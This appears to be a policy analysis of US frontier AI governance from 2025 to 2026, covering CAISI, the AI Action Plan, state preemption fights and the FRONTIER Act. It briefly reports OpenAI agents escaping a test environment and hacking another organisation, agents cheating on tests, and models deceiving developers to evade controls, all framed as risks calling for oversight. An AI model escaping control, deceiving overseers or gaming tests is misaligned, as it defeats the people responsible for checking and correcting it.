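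The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, but CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement. Gold reports in *It feels like early COVID* (CNN, August 2026) that the White House had asked it to, saying the announcement would conflict with an order Trump was about to sign. Trump signed that order on 2 June and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in testing. Gold's sources said the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

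In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo repeated the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that the center's findings helped American researchers and steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

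During the pause, NIST still released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 results after that, both about Chinese models. Secrecy about tests of American models can be justified, but it keeps outsiders from knowing whether CAISI confirmed a company's risk disclosure, contradicted it or never checked it. System cards do not provide this information either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, pointed out that recent cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

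On 29 May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, making it the NIST AI Consortium, and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and the use of American AI. Much of the earlier work was to continue, and NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may now describe their role in public only in a paragraph that NIST wrote, and NIST has a procedure for clearing their outside articles. More than 280 organisations joined the original consortium, so the restriction could quieten many of the people best placed to notice problems with the government's methods.

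### Directors, staff and money

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but he was out within four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had changed its mind while Burns was still being hired. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

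The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department's April statement that Mitchell quoted had not mentioned this. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI and still held that role in November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

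By then the White House was taking more direct control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

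CAISI had about 30 staff in August 2026 and roughly $15 million for the year. According to Transformer, $10 million of that came from Congress and the rest was half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, although most frontier developers are American. In January, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that the bill included $20 million in funding. The bill would protect CAISI from abolition by a hostile administration, but would still leave it far smaller than the British institute.

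### A new name or a lost safety office?

People disagreed from the start about how much the 2025 renaming mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented it as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece shared by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

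The record on testing supports MacKenzie. CAISI kept working on cyber, biological and chemical risks, completed dozens of evaluations and expanded its agreements from two leading American developers to five. The government is better able to check a disclosure about a chemical weapon than it was in 2024, at least if the developer cooperates.

Carvao described the wider mission more accurately. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas: AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could cover a model that misbehaves on its own, but the list doesn't mention this. CAISI has still given the subject some attention. It has discussed AI agents that cheat on tests on its research blog and asked for public comment on how to deploy agents securely. Its staff also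 included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, though by August Gold was describing him as a former adviser to the centre.

AISI's published goals did not name loss of control either, but they were broad enough to include it, and AISI existed to carry out an order that did name it. The renaming therefore removed a clear assignment to study the broader risks, but there is little public evidence that it ended a large research programme.

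The renaming took away no legal power, because AISI had none. CAISI's weakness is that officials can ignore it. Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested Anthropic's most capable model days before the government forced the company to take it offline in June 2026, but its findings seemed to have had little influence on the decision.

Lutnick's wording may no longer do much to prevent work on loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into another organisation's system, which clearly demonstrated the risk. CAISI could have started testing for such behaviour under its existing instructions. When NIST updated the centre's mission that autumn, it changed "AI" to "SI" but kept the same three examples of risk.

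## The AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the case for AI dominance

In June 2025, Lutnick gave CAISI a new mission that applied an argument senior officials had been making since February. They argued that the United States would be richer and safer if it led the world in AI, and that early safety rules could make it lose that lead. The following month, the White House turned this argument into a government-wide programme, the AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 had commissioned. The plan gave more weight to the dangers of frontier models than most of the speeches promoting it did, but it gave officials no new way to make a developer disclose or correct those dangers.

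### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of the argument on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series had been about AI safety, but Vance opened by saying he was there to talk about opportunity instead. In the speech (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*), he promised that the administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid regulation that could kill a young industry, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure that it helped workers rather than replaced them.

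Vance was suspicious of safety rules partly because, he argued, companies that already dominated a market were often the keenest on regulation. He said officials should ask whether a proposed rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He cited the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which he said left small firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of huge fines.

He also associated regulation with censorship. He objected to European rules that made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and he mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black. Lutnick made the same connection when he renamed AISI.

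The speech is remembered for Vance's line that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But he added near the end that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He compared AI to weapons like the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before, saying they are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits a stolen model or a hostile government well, but not a model that misbehaves while its own developer is running it.

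In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, thought it plausible that Vance would accept very light safety regulations. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025). A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, the president's science adviser, still described the speech as a turn "from safety to opportunity".

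### The race and what it means to win

The case for dominance starts from a race with China. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, told a conference in June 2025 that the president had instructed him to win it. MeriTalk reported that Sacks believed no other country could compete with the United States in talent, power generation and chips. At the same event, according to CIO Dive, he called it a "fallacy" that the United States was far enough ahead to do whatever it wanted. Three months later, Kratsios (2025), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, told senators that a comfortable American lead in 2020 had begun to narrow significantly by 2024.

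Officials usually defined winning the AI race in commercial terms. "The metric is market share," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), meaning the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications. He admitted this would be hard to measure.

Kratsios explained the thinking behind this in an October 2025 interview with Statecraft (2025), a newsletter about how government works. During Trump's first term, he had travelled the world asking governments to remove Huawei's telecoms equipment, which even American allies had bought because Chinese subsidies made it cheap. He concluded that having the best technology does not guarantee buyers. He thought China could not yet make enough AI chips to export many, so the United States had a year or two to become the main supplier before China caught up.

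### Early rules and leadership as a form of safety

Kratsios argues against early regulation by pointing to the history of nuclear power. By the end of 1972, the United States had 30 nuclear plants in operation, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or ordered. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, Kratsios (2025) said the country had built three commercial reactors and closed ten over the past 30 years. He blamed well-intentioned rules from the 1970s that kept getting tighter. If AI rules followed the same pattern, even a mild first rule could do great harm, because later officials would add to it without removing anything.

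Trump claimed that leadership is itself a form of safety in the speech that launched the Action Plan. Sacks (2025) summarised the speech in a thread on X. Trump acknowledged that AI brought "peril as well as progress", but he treated its power as a reason for Americans to pioneer it "first and best". He said the greatest threat of all was forfeiting the race and so pushing America's partners towards rival technology.

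Kratsios made the case more fully when Statecraft asked what he would tell people who worry about where AI is heading. He answered that the United States could not control AI at home and expect the rest of the world to follow, and that other countries were developing it with very different values. He said American companies thought carefully about how to build AI, so the world would be better off using their technology.

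The case for AI dominance is serious because if one country holds back, others will still develop the technology, and a less careful government may get it first. Anyone who proposes slowing American developers has to explain why that would not happen.

### What the White House published

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), as the Action Plan is formally titled, came out on 23 July 2025 under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. It has three pillars:

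- **Innovation** covers deregulation, openly available models, scientific research and the use of AI in government and industry.
- **Infrastructure** covers data centres, chip factories, the electricity grid and cybersecurity.
- **International diplomacy and security** covers exports of American AI, controls on chips, and the testing of frontier models for national security risks.

The plan does not number its recommendations, so people count them differently. Kratsios put the total at almost 100, GovCIO's *One Year Later* (2026) put it at more than 90, and the most detailed review counted 103.

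Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" addressed ideological bias in the models that agencies use. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" was meant to speed up construction, and "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" created a programme to sell packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. None of the orders was devoted to the plan's recommendations on dangerous capabilities.

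The plan is a statement of policy and does not legally bind private companies. To carry out its recommendations, agencies must use the powers and money they already have or get more from Congress.

### Its recommendations on risk

The plan's introduction promises to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", and several later sections are more specific. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and tells agencies to recruit leading researchers to help.

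The stated reason for testing American models is that they are ahead of foreign ones, so their dangers are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have. Officials could justify testing an American model as early warning about a Chinese one. The results would be just as useful for checking the American developer's disclosures.

The plan also acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It therefore calls for a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. The plan justifies this research on military grounds, since commanders cannot rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. The same research would also help developers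 find out whether a model was deceiving them.

The plan also recommended ways to prepare for failures. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, was to add AI to the playbooks that agencies follow after an attack, with instructions to consult CAISI where appropriate. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a centre where operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. These measures could limit the damage from an accident but would do less to prevent one, because a developer that saw alarming behaviour in its own laboratory would not have to tell the centre.

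NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms of AI systems. The plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This narrowed the government's idea of risk but did not affect NIST's work on weapons or cyberattacks. The recommendation reflects the same distrust of "safety" that Vance expressed in Paris.

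### Federal money and state rules

Trump said at the launch that the country needed one federal standard that "supersedes all states". The plan was more cautious. It recommended withholding AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

The White House budget office was to work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding. Before making an award, an agency would consider the state's "AI regulatory climate", and it could limit funding that the state's rules might make less effective. For example, if a state required an outside audit of every medical AI system, an agency might decide that audits would delay a hospital AI project and give the grant to another state. The agency would find it harder to apply this reasoning to a law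 that requires frontier developers to publish their safety tests, because such a law would hardly affect the hospitals.

The plan did not define which state AI rules were burdensome. Its funding proposal put pressure on states but did not preempt their laws, because a state willing to lose federal funding could keep its law. The plan also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's duties under the Communications Act, the main federal law on telecoms. That review might have led to preemption. Trump returned to funding conditions in a December 2025 executive order.

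### No duty to report and no power to halt

If a developer discovered during training that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the plan would not require it to report the discovery. The company could choose to tell CAISI, which could test the model if the company agreed. The plan set no threshold of computing power or capability at which officials had to warn other agencies or ask for stronger safeguards, and it did not propose a power to delay the release. It described the choice of whether and how to release an open or closed model as "fundamentally up to the developer", although nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded its weights.

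The plan called for intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI to collect and share intelligence on frontier AI projects in other countries. It included no similar measure for American projects to replace the reports that Trump had cancelled in January.

A general dislike of conditions does not explain these gaps, because the plan used federal money as leverage on several other subjects.

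| Subject | What the plan recommended | Consequence of not complying |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias in AI models | Contract only with developers that ensure their models are objective | Loss of federal contracts |
| State AI rules | Consider a state's rules when awarding AI-related funds | Possible loss of some funding |
| DNA ordered by federally funded researchers | Require suppliers that screen orders and verify customers | Enforcement, in place of voluntary attestation |
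| Dangerous capabilities in frontier models | Test in partnership with developers | None |

The entry on DNA is the most revealing. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may need to order pieces of its genetic material, and an AI model might help them build it. The plan did not rely on voluntary promises to stop such orders, but it did rely on voluntary cooperation from AI developers. The administration could have made reporting of dangerous test results a condition of federal contracts, as it did with requirements on bias. This would have been a start, although it would have missed developers that did not sell to the government.

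The plan may also have made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) less willing to use its existing legal authority against AI companies. The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which could apply to a developer that misled the public about its model's safety. The plan called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden to ensure that none rested on a legal theory that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told officials to seek changes to completed orders and settlements that imposed such a burden. The FTC's authority remained intact, but its staff had reason to expect trouble if they used it against an AI company.

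By contrast, the AI Action Plan also suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. A regulator could cite this recommendation to justify relying on CAISI's results, though the plan did not direct any agency to do so.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published the most detailed public audit of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). It judged that, as of 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine more. It could not verify the other 33 from public information. It counted a recommendation as completed if an agency had produced a public administrative output, which is easier than achieving the intended result. It found the most progress where an agency could finish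 the job by publishing a document, and the least where the agency had to build something or persuade others to cooperate.

Programmes to spread the use of AI moved quickly. GovCIO reported that the Pentagon's AI platform, launched in December 2025, had passed 1.5 million active users by June 2026. Results were slower on exports and infrastructure. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages, and the Wilson Center found no completed data centre that it could credit to the plan.

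The clearest results on risk were CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models and its testing agreements with American developers. The Wilson Center found no public record of how other agencies were using CAISI's findings, no new government-wide enforcement of DNA screening, and no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Its review does not discuss the DARPA programme, the incident playbooks or the revision of NIST's framework, though some of these may be among the recommendations it could not verify.

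The White House seems to have cared less about this part of the plan. In his January 2026 *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*, Kratsios (2026) reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. His written statement reported progress on all three and did not mention testing frontier models.

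### Objections and replies

Vance's warning about incumbents applies poorly to the rule that Trump had just revoked. The GDPR affects small firms, whereas Biden's reporting duty would have covered only a few wealthy companies. A large company may well support a safety rule for selfish reasons, but officials would learn whether the danger is real by testing the model, not by examining the company's motives.

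Defenders of the plan can reply that regulation tends to expand. The plan objects that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about what might have come next. Kratsios' account of nuclear power makes that fear reasonable. But Congress could address it with a narrow law that has an expiry date, an option the plan does not consider.

The plan also contains evidence that too few rules can slow the adoption of AI. It says that hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt the technology partly because of distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If market share decides the race, buyers' trust matters a great deal. The administration responded by having NIST develop voluntary standards, which may be enough for many ordinary products but are less reassuring for frontier models, because one careless developer could harm people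 who never chose to use its product.

Some critics doubted that the administration was taking the race with China seriously enough. Axios noted in September 2025 that the administration had been somewhat looser than Biden's about selling chips to China. Sacks called himself a "China hawk" and rejected calls for a harder line in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). Kratsios told Statecraft that the government still limited adversaries' access to the most advanced chips. Even so, selling chips to a rival and spending a month on safety tests could both shorten the American lead, so officials who accept the first risk for commercial reasons need to explain why they consider the second unacceptable.

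The claim that leadership provides safety is right about one danger, a hostile government getting a powerful AI system first. It is much weaker for dangers from American models, which criminals could misuse, spies could steal or developers could fail to control. The plan's reasoning implies that American models will usually reach dangerous capabilities first. CAISI's 2026 tests fit this, since the leading American models got much further through a simulated cyberattack than the Chinese ones.

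The United States could also use some of its lead over China to test models before release. In June 2026 Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and warned that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A month of testing would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead if all other work stopped, but the loss would probably be smaller because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the last one. The loss would grow if testing took much longer or if officials used it to delay models without good reason.

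Some specialists in AI risk thought the plan was better than its rhetoric. LawAI, a research group that studies AI and the law, praised its sections on frontier evaluations and interpretability. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the plan would increase oversight while keeping America's lead, but worried that the provisions on state funding and "objective" models would divide the parties. The text supports this view. It treats weapons risks as serious, states that developers do not fully understand their models, and gives CAISI a clear job. But LawAI also wanted the government to have the authority to guard against these risks, which the plan did not propose.

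Sacks still opposed stronger measures after he gave up his White House title. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he feared pessimism about AI could lose the race. In June he warned against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The next month, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted him blaming the push for controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

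These are arguments against licensing, which requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. They are much weaker against a reporting requirement like Biden's, which did not delay any release.

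## Bills in Congress on state AI laws and federal powers, 2025 to 2026

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. Three weeks later, the AI Action Plan proposed withholding money from states with burdensome AI rules. Republican leaders tried again to block state AI regulation that autumn and failed. In 2026, members of both parties began to offer federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for limits on state law. Some of their bills also included an explicit federal power to halt a dangerous model. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

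### The ten-year moratorium

The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, usually called the moratorium, began in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the package on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with an exception for laws that helped companies use AI. The wording was broad enough to cover laws on hiring software as well as frontier models.

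The package went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the usual 60 votes to end debate. Reconciliation bills may deal only with federal spending and revenue, so a ban on state laws did not qualify on its own. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, therefore proposed giving a share of $500 million in new broadband funding only to states that complied with the ban.

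Cruz argued that state regulation would hold back the market (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Privacy groups, state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected. State lawmakers had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that year, and many state leaders said they were acting because Congress had not. They wanted to protect people from deepfake scams, algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

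Republicans were divided too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz that included some exceptions. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban altogether. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once the compromise collapsed, and within months Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass one.

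Still, the vote mattered for risk disclosures, because under the House version California and New York could not have enforced the frontier safety laws they passed later that year. Trump had already cancelled Biden's reporting rule, so no government in the United States would have had an AI-specific law requiring developers to disclose dangerous capabilities.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

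In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders wanted to put a new ban in the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this act every year to set military policy, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump supported the idea on social media, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He warned that China would otherwise catch up, but he did not say what the standard would require.

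Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter, an adviser at a civil rights group, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defence and that technology companies were spending even more on lobbying. The House passed the defence bill without the ban in the week of 8 December, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws the same month.

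### One market or fifty sets of rules

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one frontier model and offers it everywhere, so if a large state regulates training or testing, its rule in practice applies to the whole country. People in Texas then live with a decision by California legislators they cannot vote out. If many states do this, a developer has to follow many definitions, forms and deadlines for the same model. The federal government also has classified knowledge and specialist testers that no state can match.

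State deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents differ but do not conflict. California gives frontier developers 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company can satisfy all three states by always reporting within 72 hours, at a cost that is probably small for one that spends billions of dollars on AI. State laws that required different models would be a bigger problem. A developer could not easily comply if one state required it to remove certain material from its training data and another required it to keep the same material.

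A simpler weakness of the 2025 proposals was that they put no federal standard in place of the state rules. Large technology companies want preemption badly, so members who grant it without conditions give up their best means of getting the industry to accept safety duties, even if Congress remains free to write a standard later. Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A state that discovered a new danger in the second year would have had to persuade Congress to act or wait another eight years.

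The argument for one national rulebook is good for laws on developing frontier models. It is much weaker for laws on how a school, landlord or hospital uses AI, since states already regulate all three. It also supports having a federal rule, which neither of the 2025 attempts included.

### The bargain offered in June 2026

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that Washington's approach to AI changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. Before then, according to Bullock, senior officials had mostly dismissed AI's national security risks and tried to preempt state safety laws.

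On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing a bill. The draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws on how people use AI. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expected state rules on companion chatbots, for example, to survive.

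In return, the draft would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identified and managed catastrophic risks. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put the revenue threshold for the largest developers at $500 million a year. Frontier developers would also have had to publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in most cases and within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk.

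Under the draft, independent verification organisations, which are private auditors with a federal licence, would have reviewed each large developer every six months and judged whether its safeguards were adequate. CAISI's director could have demanded an extra audit after an incident. The draft would also have established CAISI in law with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is ten times its regular 2026 budget.

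The draft would have let federal and state attorneys general seek fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders against developers that broke the rules. But it contained no emergency power to stop a model simply because it was dangerous, so a company that published its framework, followed it and reported honestly could still have released a model that alarmed its auditor.

OpenAI's own proposal that week would similarly have given officials more information about dangerous models but no power to stop them. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI wanted a federal body to conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models before release, but that body could not have blocked the release.

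The draft's limits on state law were its most contentious part. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The draft would also have displaced California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The boundary between AI development and use was also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but it was less sure about a law that forced a developer to change how it trained the underlying model.

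The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections from industry, labour and civil society groups. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

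### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these objections in a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it with four other members on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, said the escape was exactly the kind of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors".

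The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table. The money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
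| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; regularly report risks from the company's own use of its models |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously |

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control over the model, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has increased. The June draft left deception out, although the state laws included it.

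Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they published, but they would have to send the government a full copy. They could not knowingly make false statements in their reports on new models. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill's 10^26 threshold may become outdated because the Commerce Department could raise it by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. Biden's order had let the commerce secretary lower it.

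#### Who would check the developers

The licensed verifiers would have access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unedited records, and would report to the government at least every six months. They would judge whether the developer had done enough for the "anticipated benefits" of its model to outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be:

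0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

A verifier who compared only averages could approve the model if its expected benefits were worth more than that, as they probably would be for a successful frontier model. A more cautious verifier could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The bill permits either approach, so approval would depend heavily on the regulations Commerce wrote for these assessments.

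Each developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so it would be tempted to pick a lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and would let Commerce revoke their licences if models they have approved turn out to be unsafe. But it would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Verifiers might refuse the work without that protection, though it removes one reason for them to be careful.

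If the verifier recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether those steps were enough. The bill itself would not require the developer to carry out every recommendation, but Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

The bill gives most of its federal duties to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, which would have had most of these duties under the June draft. The new office would need to find its own experts or borrow CAISI's.

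#### The power to halt a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the June draft, this means a danger to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property, but the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: provide help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

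The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based only on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding.

If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The secretary would then have up to 30 days to hold it and decide, which could take until 10 April. The provisional order would expire on 15 April, leaving the secretary as few as five days to issue a final one. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful,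 but no court could review a provisional order while it was in force, except on constitutional grounds.

Officials could order a halt to a release or allow it to go ahead with specified safeguards. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is the most usable power in any of the detailed bills, and its legal test may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of harm, so a secretary who wanted to act could argue that a foreseeable danger from a model in use today is present. Verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could then do nothing, because the bill says only that the secretary "may" issue an order.

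The secretary also would not always hear of a danger in time. If a developer found in testing that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the 72-hour reporting rule would probably not apply, because no weights had been stolen and nobody had lost control of the model. A verifier with continuous access might notice, but only the largest companies need one. A smaller developer could wait to disclose this until it published its report on the day of release. The bill does not bring back the advance notice of large training runs that Commerce proposed in 2024.

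The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. This would protect companies from improvised restrictions, such as the export-control order that took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026. But officials could still use other laws to restrict a model for less urgent reasons, so they might have more freedom to act on a moderate danger than on a catastrophic one.

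The same week, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such an order.

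#### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would preempt only state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. States would keep their powers over child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. The narrower scope won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. But the preemption would be permanent, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

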